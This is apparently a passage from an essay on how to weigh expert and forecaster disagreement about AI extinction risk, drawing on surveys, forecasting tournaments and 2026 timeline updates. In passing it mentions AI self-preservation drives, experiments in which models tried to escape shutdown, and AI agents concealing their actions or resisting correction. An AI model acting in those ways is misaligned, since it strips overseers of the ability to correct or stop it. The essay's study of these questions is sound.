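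Experts on each side of the AI dispute have not formed their opinions independently, though neither side consists of gurus and followers. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* attributes the inaction of machine-learning researchers less to worked-out beliefs than to an implicit sense that things go well by default. If that is right, a thousand researchers who share this sense have not made a thousand separate assessments. Many safety researchers learned their arguments from the same few writers.

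Goldman accepts that the number of experts on one side can be persuasive when nearly all of them agree and have thought at least partly for themselves. AI researchers are too divided for that. Small tallies also depend on who chose the panel. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of five experts, three of whom said no, but a different editor could have found five who said yes.

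Credentials don't separate the sides either. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award, and LeCun disagrees with the other two about extinction. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* points out that critics used to complain that few modern machine-learning experts endorsed alignment researchers' concerns, and that Hinton and Bengio's support has made this complaint hard to sustain. But the three won the award for making neural networks work, and no institution awards qualifications in predicting whether AI will cause human extinction.

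Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it, and a prediction of survival to 2100 can't be confirmed until 2100. People in the dispute have records on shorter-range questions, but someone can forecast benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about extinction.

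The remaining source, interests and biases, helps most when only one expert has a motive to mislead, but here both sides have motives.

### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Some experts ask to be trusted because of their long experience, even when they can't fully explain their judgments. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes when such trust makes sense. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuition and Klein much of his studying its successes, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

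Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. They had seen many sick infants and soon learned which ones had been infected. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting at the other extreme. They call it a zero-validity environment, meaning that outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

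AI extinction fails both conditions. No earlier case exists from which anyone could have learned the warning signs, and no forecaster has had feedback. The feedback engineers get from smaller failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, could mislead them. A sceptic might argue that engineers have always managed to repair the damage, but that experience covers only repairable faults, and nobody would survive to learn from a fault that killed everyone. Pessimists are no better placed, because imagining many ways for AI to kill everyone doesn't show them which would work.

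Kahneman and Klein also found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that skill is usually *fractionated*, meaning a professional can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but miss signs of fraud. Similarly, a researcher may know how to train a better neural network without knowing how its distant successors will behave, and he can't judge the limits of his skill by how certain he feels.

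Some writers conclude that expertise is worth nothing here. According to *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a physician reads an MRI scan better than an eight-year-old does, but perhaps we should give their views on a coming apocalypse equal weight. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. This conclusion goes further than Kahneman and Klein, whose two conditions apply to intuition. Other people can examine an explicit argument step by step, so it does not depend on whether its inventor has had feedback. The conditions are therefore a strong reason to distrust a p(doom) reported as a gut feeling, but a much weaker reason to ignore an expert on a step of the argument that she has studied.

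### What each group knows

Four groups have some claim to be experts, and each knows about different steps of the standard argument.

| Group | What it knows | Premises it can help to judge | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How current systems learn and where they fail | Whether AI will outperform humans, and in part whether its goals will differ from those intended | Fast, but only on systems that exist |
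| AI safety researchers | Arguments and experiments about goals, deception and control | Whether AI will have unintended goals and resist interference, and whether people could correct it | Some, from tests on current models |
| Specialists in a pathway, such as virology or nuclear command | What it takes to make a pathogen or launch a weapon | Whether AI would have the means to kill everyone | Some, from human attackers and accidents |
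| Generalist forecasters | How often similar things happen, and how to combine probabilities | The whole argument, but none of it in depth | Prompt, on questions that resolve within a few years |

Specialists in fields such as virology are the easiest group to overlook. The researchers in most surveys of AI opinion may know nothing about virology, though a virus is one of the most common extinction scenarios. Xing, who has a doctorate in microbiology, is an exception. He knows how living things resist assembly, which is directly relevant to whether an AI could build a virus, but less so to whether it could solve problems that defeat human microbiologists. Nobody has studied that last question at first hand.

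Generalist forecasters, by contrast, have little specialised knowledge but a lot of practice at turning mixed evidence into a probability. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found large disagreements between generalists and *domain experts*, people recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk.

### Epistemic trespassing

People with expertise in one field often pass judgment in another where they have none. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, gives the example of Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne holds that an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and that a trespasser lacks at least one of these.

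Trespassing is hardest to avoid on what Ballantyne calls *hybridized questions*, which need evidence or skills from several fields. One of his examples is what killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether AI will kill humanity is at least as hybridized. LeCun trespasses on evolutionary biology when he says where the urge to dominate comes from, and Soares trespasses on biotechnology when he suggests that an AI might use an automated laboratory. A virologist who dismisses the whole danger trespasses on computer science. By Ballantyne's standard, anyone who gives an overall probability of extinction is partly outside their own field.

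Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer, and people in this dispute use versions of all of them.

Some critics of AI safety research imply that it has no evidence worth knowing. Ballantyne accepts that outsiders can dismiss astrology on these grounds, but he warns that researchers are quick to dismiss fields they don't work in, and says outsiders need good reason to think a field worthless. Khlaaf tries to give such a reason by objecting that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Her objection has some force against claims about superintelligence, but much less against experiments in which models tried to escape shutdown, because those experiments could have come out differently.

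Some pessimists treat their own argument as conclusive and think the details of other fields don't matter. They reason that a sufficiently intelligent system could overcome any practical obstacle, including the difficulty of building a virus. That premise is contested, and Ballantyne doubts that anyone has conclusive evidence on a question that well-informed people are still arguing about.

The last defence is that skills carry over from one field to another. Ballantyne reviews psychological research suggesting that they carry over poorly when the new problem is very different from the old one. They can carry over to similar problems. When the psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high-school students to reconstruct the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents, historians of other periods did worse than specialists in American history but better than the students. Generalist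 forecasters have the best claim to this defence, because weighing evidence and assigning probabilities are much the same across topics, though even transferable skills require background knowledge.

*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises an obvious objection to the idea of trespassing, which is that somebody has to decide where the boundaries are. If the question of extinction risk belongs to AI safety researchers, then LeCun is the trespasser, but if it belongs to machine-learning researchers, then many of the people warning about extinction are. Calling someone a trespasser can therefore be a way of claiming the question for one's own field. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided that trespassers know how and to whom they should defer. By deferring, they mean taking other people's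 opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously, which is less than adopting those opinions.

Ballantyne recommends working with people from the other fields or answering a narrower question. An expert can also stay inside her field by giving a conditional answer. A virologist can estimate how likely a pathogen that kills everyone would be if an AI could plan experiments as well as her best colleagues, and leave AI researchers to estimate how likely such an AI is. Suppose machine-learning researchers gave 70% to the premise about capability, safety researchers 50% to the two premises about goals taken together, virologists and weapons specialists 20% to the premise about means, and security engineers 50% to the premise that people would fail to correct the fault. The product is 3.5%.

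That figure would draw on more knowledge than any one person's p(doom), but it could still easily be wrong. Each group would have to assume that the earlier premises were true, and the virologists would have to imagine an AI better at virology than they are. If they imagined a human terrorist instead, their 20% would be too low. Someone would also have to catch such mistakes and combine the estimates, which is probably the most useful thing a generalist could do.

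### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

If most AI researchers have never encountered the main arguments about extinction, they are not experts on it even in Goldman's weaker sense. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether they had by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. About 10% replied. All 111 respondents had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or worked in it professionally for at least a year.

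Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 9.3% were AI safety researchers, which would be about ten of the 111. But the safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements about AI. Most came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, an AI safety programme that also funded the study. Their answers can't represent the whole field of AI safety.

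Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field found that their opinions formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

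People don't divide neatly between these clusters of opinions. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since someone who puts the risk at 2% and thinks newspapers imply 20% should agree with both.

The averages also suggest that the groups disagree more about whether humans could correct a dangerous system than about whether it would try to preserve itself, though seven people is a small sample. On whether self-preservation drives will emerge, safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35. On whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93.

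Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including *instrumental convergence*. This is the technical name for the standard argument's third premise, that intelligent agents tend to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their main goals are. In his abstract, Field reports that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" the term, but in his table he reports that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The two figures can't both be right as worded, because if only 21% had heard of the term, 79% had not, and the table's figure would have to be at least that high.

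The abstract describes the 21% wrongly. According to the body of the paper, they are the respondents who said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little. So 37% knew at least a little about it, and the share who had heard of it is higher, because some of the other 63% had too.

Many respondents who didn't know the term had evidently come across the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves. Most didn't know the term, yet about half (51%) agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs.

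Familiarity with instrumental convergence was weakly associated with concern. Its correlation with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 29% thought that future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. The first group had only about 23 people, so the difference amounts to two or three people and could easily be chance.

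The gap was larger for *scalable oversight*, the set of methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans. Only 15% of those familiar with it thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But 15% is about four people out of 26, and the 26 probably include the seven safety researchers, whose average was too low for any of them to have agreed. Without those seven, the figure is four out of 19, or 21%. So part of the gap probably reflects the opinions of people who had already chosen to work on AI safety.

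### Ignorance or self-selection

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. An AI researcher gave a similar account in *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, 2023). The researcher once assumed that colleagues had good reasons for not worrying about extinction, but after ten years in the field decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. In this account, most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded after several rounds of hype had come to nothing.

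Causation could also run the other way, as it could among the summit's attendees, because researchers who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety. Forecasting studies that recruit domain experts can have the same problem because, as *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* notes, people already worried about AI are more likely to volunteer.

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an older AI Impacts analysis of when human-level AI would arrive, ran into the same difficulty. The median forecast of people working on AGI was about two decades earlier than that of other AI researchers. This could be because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, but they may also know more about the subject, and AI Impacts could not rule that out.

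Ignorance can't be the whole explanation of scepticism. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett of people working on AI safety and governance. The median estimate of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The respondent who said 0.1% had presumably heard the arguments many times. Self-selection can't be the whole explanation either if anyone has ever changed their mind after studying the subject.

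Field's reading experiment comes closest to testing the two explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's passage the most convincing. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern overall, but Field found no significant effect.

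If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a good introduction to the arguments should have changed people's views, so the result counts slightly against that explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because only 87 respondents got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and the study could have detected only a large effect with so few readers. The reading also took less than five minutes, which makes it a poor substitute for years of study.

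A longer experiment could separate the two explanations. A university could offer 400 doctoral students in machine learning a ten-week course on the standard argument and the best objections to it, and randomly choose 200 to take it in the first year. Researchers would ask all 400 how keen they were to take the course, and would record their estimates of extinction risk before it, just after it and a year later. If ignorance causes scepticism, the students who took the course should end up more worried than those who had to wait. If self-selection explains the correlation, the keenest students should be more worried from the start, and the course should make little difference. If both effects appeared, the experiment would show which was larger.

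Researchers could also follow new doctoral students for ten years to see whether concern came before or after close study, and who left the field. They would need to account for the possibility that people who join a safety organisation absorb its opinions from colleagues. This would look like the effect of learning, but it would make members less independent, so their agreement would count for less in Goldman's formula.

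Even if study changed people's opinions a great deal, that would not show that the arguments are sound, because a course can persuade people of something false. It would help to test how well each side knows the other's arguments. Field measured how well researchers knew the vocabulary of AI safety and of machine learning, but not how well the worried respondents knew the best objections to their own view. If the people who could state both cases accurately agreed with one another, that would be much better evidence than a correlation between opinion and knowledge of vocabulary.

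### Motives on both sides

Money can affect experts' conclusions even when nobody lies. Goldman cites research showing that 38% of economic studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when non-profit organisations sponsored them, compared with 5% when drug companies did. The companies may have paid for studies only when they expected favourable results, and the researchers may have believed what they wrote. A reader would still be wise to trust the two sets of studies differently.

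Those who call the warnings marketing have a plausible argument. A company that says its product is powerful enough to end the world is also saying that it is powerful, and a rich company may find it easier than its smaller rivals to comply with rules written for dangerous technology. This explanation fits vague talk of godlike machines in the future, but it doesn't fit well with Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, because few customers or regulators would find the lack of a plan attractive.

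AI companies also have strong reasons to play the danger down. Fear of extinction could lead to restrictions on training new models, make investors nervous and discourage talented people from joining. Staff have salaries and often shares at stake, and most people would find it uncomfortable to believe that their work might kill their children. These pressures can make researchers less curious about arguments that AI is dangerous, even if nobody lies.

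Safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is serious, and their staff would have to find other work if it turned out to be trivial. Hardly anyone enters the field to get rich, because the same skills can earn far more in building AI. The incentive to believe in the danger grows over time, since a researcher who has warned about extinction for ten years would lose a career, a reputation and perhaps a circle of friends by deciding that it was a mistake. But fundraising does not reward the highest possible estimate. Donors want to hear that the danger is large and that their money can reduce it, so an organisation that put the risk at 99.99% would struggle to explain what the money was for.

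Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is the hardest kind for a novice to detect, because the people she would ask have it too. Machine-learning researchers mostly earn their living by making AI more capable, and safety researchers mostly earn theirs by treating it as dangerous. Asking more people from either field will not cancel out that field's bias. Academic specialists in virology or nuclear command have less to gain from either answer about AI risk, which is another reason to ask them about the step of an extinction scenario they know.

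A reader should discount a statement more when it suits the speaker's motives than when it goes against them. Suppose a safety organisation would publish a warning 90% of the time if the risk were serious and 60% of the time if it were slight, and would otherwise publish a reassurance. Its warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should barely change a reader's estimate of the risk. Its reassurance would have a ratio of 10% to 40%, or one-quarter, and should lower that estimate a lot. The reverse holds for a chipmaker, whose warnings would be much stronger evidence than its reassurances.

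## Whether forecasting records show whom to trust

Both sides of the dispute have motives that could distort what they say, but forecasts can be checked against results regardless of the forecaster's motives. A reader could therefore trust whichever side has the better record on questions that resolve within a few years, if skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began an experiment that could test whether it does.

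### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023), and everyone debated again before submitting new forecasts.

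Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that helped other people forecast better. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay out on the long-range questions, so they used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions were most accurate got the highest scores.

A summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts about AI. A catastrophe meant the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

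| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave some mundane reasons for this. The debate took place in written comment threads, and one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question by the time it arrived. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts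 had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the tournament is weak evidence that either side heard the other's best case and rejected it, although a later project with closer engagement also produced little agreement.

Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon. But under the standard argument for AI risk, the danger comes from systems much more capable than those of 2022, so someone who accepted that argument and reasoned perfectly would also expect little harm by 2024 and a great deal by 2100. The pattern therefore can't show which explanation is right.

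The worried participants also overestimated how much AI risk other people would forecast. This finding is harder for them to explain, because nothing in the standard argument implies that other people accept it. Someone who spends a lot of time among like-minded people could easily make this mistake. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

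Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement about AI may be about how fragile the world is. A record of forecasting benchmark scores would do little to show who is right about that.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

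| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio for the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65. Someone who began with even odds between the two pictures would then end at 65 to 1, or more than 98% confident in the experts' picture.

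However, the outcomes were not independent. Companies spent far more on training language models after 2022, and the same models improved at mathematics, exams and reading together. Someone who learned in 2024 that models were doing better than expected on the MATH benchmark would not have been very surprised by their results on MMLU.

The opposite extreme is that AI progress could only be fast or slow, with all four results certain if it was fast and impossible if it was slow. The experts gave the four results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, which in this case means they gave fast progress about a 25% and a 10% chance respectively. The four results then count as a single observation favoring the experts by a ratio of 2.5, and a reader who began at even odds should be only 71% confident in the experts. The true ratio lies somewhere between 2.5 and 65, probably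 much nearer 2.5, because the results had so much in common.

If the four results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' forecasts about 1 in 32,000. Both groups thought this combination unlikely, so even a ratio of about 65 between their forecasts would show only which group was less wrong.

The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute counted every subject, leaving only small differences in accuracy that were not statistically significant. On green technology the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the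 actual amount was 0.01 million. In all these cases the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. This seems partly to reflect a general readiness to expect change, which made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. If so, their success on AI is weaker evidence that they understood it.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. They did much better than educated members of the public, and the median of all their forecasts did much better than a typical participant. The questions favored the simple rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. The no-change rule would also give human extinction a probability of zero, and that forecast would count as correct unless extinction happened.

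The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their long-range estimates of risk. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate, so the scores are no reason to move towards either side. Forecasting skill could still matter for long-range judgment, because 38 questions, many on topics such as carbon capture, are a noisy measure of skill, and that noise can hide a correlation. The result might also be different on AI questions alone, where the more worried group had the better record.

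### Why nobody can score the extinction forecasts

Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, and smaller probabilities require more of them. Telling a person who is right to say 0.38% from one who is right to say 3% would take the results of at least a hundred or so comparable questions. Superforecasters earned their title on questions about politics and economics that mostly resolved within two years, and few of those involved probabilities well below 1%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who led the tournament research, said that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

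Waiting for the outcome will not do much to show which group to trust either. If AI has not caused extinction by the end of 2030, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.9999% and the experts 99.98%, a likelihood ratio of 1.0002. Survival to 2100 would give a ratio of 99.62% to 97%, or about 1.03. A reader who started at even odds should then have just under 51% confidence in the superforecasters.

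The organisers hoped that reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict other participants' forecasts, might partly fill the gap. In both groups, the people who scored best were less worried than the rest. The median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% for all AI experts, and 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

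This would be good news if people who predict other forecasters well also predict the future well, but there is little evidence that they do. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting one another, and the institute and Hadshar note that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. A scoring rule that rewards knowing what others think will favour people whose opinions are close to the majority's. Superforecasters outnumbered AI experts by about three to one, so it is unsurprising that the experts who scored best had views closer to the superforecasters'.

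### AI forecasts since 2025

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after the tournament's first results. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and they did so slightly.

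Todd had argued in 2025 that AI might soon match humans, and he chose which forecasts to review, so his ranking is less neutral than the tournament's. But his selection can hardly explain errors this large. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable in stature to the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July.

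Extending the trend can be a good rule, but forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend. Todd was more bullish than most and still underestimated AI progress. He forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, and it reached 94% by September. He blames this partly on having assumed a rate of progress between the trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, when the faster one continued.

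A group of mostly worried people forecast AI benchmark scores more accurately, though over a shorter period. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a maths benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a test of hacking skill (62%, against a result of 82%) and slightly too high for one of software engineering (88%, against 80.9%).

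Their forecasts about AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. They expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so a year's results did not show which view of the longer term was right.

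In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the most dramatic revision, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of anyone at their organisation, the AI Futures Project, had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The revision followed an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project had published in 2025 and that many readers had thought wildly aggressive.

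This counts against the group's forecasting record as well as for it. Its most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration either.

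Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and the August and November updates also moved dates earlier. Well-calibrated forecasters can't predict which way they will next revise a forecast, because if they could, they would revise it now. Three revisions in the same direction are therefore evidence that the group reacted too slowly to new information, but weak evidence, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

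Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind the latest revision because Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, saying they could help competitors (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of the 2027 milestone at somewhat under 50%. He is very worried about AI himself but fears that some people are overreacting.

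Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the more basic criticism that forecasters have trusted benchmarks too much. At an 80% success rate, AI could complete real work tasks that would take a human about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were more than thirty times higher, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than a hundred times too high. Part of the gap, but not all of it, arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, and an expert may need only a tenth as long. *AI 2027* may therefore have underestimated how fast research would progress and greatly overestimated how fast AI would become able to work reliably alone. How a reader judges its record will depend on which measure matters more for the danger.

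### What a good record on AI progress is worth

In March 2026, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus endorsed the writer Casey Mock's view that the predictions of people who warn of doom have been wrong "nearly without exception". That view is hard to defend when the predictions are about capabilities. Many people who warned of extinction had said for years that AI would improve quickly and eventually speed up its own development, and both have happened. Most researchers expected much slower progress at the time, which makes these correct predictions more impressive than if everyone had shared them.

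They have also often erred by expecting AI to progress too slowly. In an influential 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra correctly assumed that greater computing power would drive progress, but she put the arrival of human-level AI in the 2050s, probably about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Teams in the 2022 tournament who doubted the danger argued that progress might stall without new breakthroughs. This was one of the main reasons for low estimates of risk, and it is no longer convincing. Anyone who gave a low probability for that reason should now give a higher one and listen more carefully to the people who warned them not to count on a stall.

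A sceptic can accept all of that and still deny that it is much evidence about extinction. Fast progress is evidence against people who expected slow progress, but plenty of people expect AI to become extremely capable and to do enormous good. Such an optimist and a pessimist who expects everyone to die might make exactly the same forecast of next year's benchmark scores. If they do, the scores are equally likely on both views, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

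Different expectations about AI progress account for some of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts, but most of it remains when both groups assume the same progress. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

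That comparison may understate the importance of speed, because AI that arrives in 2030 has forty more years to do harm before 2100 than AI that arrives in 2070. When the institute moved the deadline to 2200, the superforecasters gave 3% and the experts 7%, only a little over twice as much. A superforecaster who now expects such AI within a few years should therefore probably give more than 1% for 2100. But much of the remaining gap is about what goals such an AI would have and whether people could stop it, and benchmark scores and revenue figures offer little evidence on either question.

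Forecasts about AI's effects on the world have a worse record than forecasts about its abilities. In 2016 Hinton predicted that within about five years computers would make radiologists obsolete by reading scans better than they could. There are now around a hundred approved AI systems for interpreting scans, and radiologists are still in demand. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton explaining that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that his idea of the job had come from a former student who did nothing but read scans. He predicted the machines' abilities more accurately than he predicted hospitals' response. The last two premises of the standard argument depend on similar judgments about what an AI could do in the physical world and how people would react.

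Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, draws the same distinction and asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd agrees that large effects on employment and economic output had not appeared by October 2026, but says that he and most other forecasters had not expected them by then. The absence of these effects counts against people who predicted early upheaval, but it is weak evidence about extinction. In the scenarios that most frighten Kokotajlo and his colleagues, AI automates AI research before it transforms the rest of the economy, so life outside the laboratories could look fairly normal until late in the process.

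At least one forecast in Epoch AI's analysis was more relevant to the disputed premises than benchmark scores were. The median participant gave only a 30% chance that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would raise from "medium" to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help people create biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The criteria for a "high" rating included meaningfully helping someone with only basic training to create such a threat, and OpenAI's models reached that level. A mostly worried group had therefore underestimated the chance of a step towards catastrophe. But this was a single question, and helping a person to make a weapon is far less than killing everyone.

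The tournament's next results, due in 2030, will mostly add to the forecasters' record on AI capability. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. A record more relevant to extinction would cover how often AI agents conceal what they have done or resist correction, and how quickly people catch them. Forecasters could answer such questions every year, and the results would test the premises that still divide optimists and pessimists who both expect rapid progress.

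## How far to move towards people who disagree

Credentials and forecasting records don't settle whose judgment of extinction risk is better, so a reader who has studied the arguments and reached her own estimate has to decide how far to change it when someone who seems equally capable reaches a very different one. Philosophers call this the problem of *peer disagreement*. An *epistemic peer* is someone you would have judged, before learning of the disagreement, to be as likely as you to be right on the question.

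### The restaurant bill and the equal-weight view

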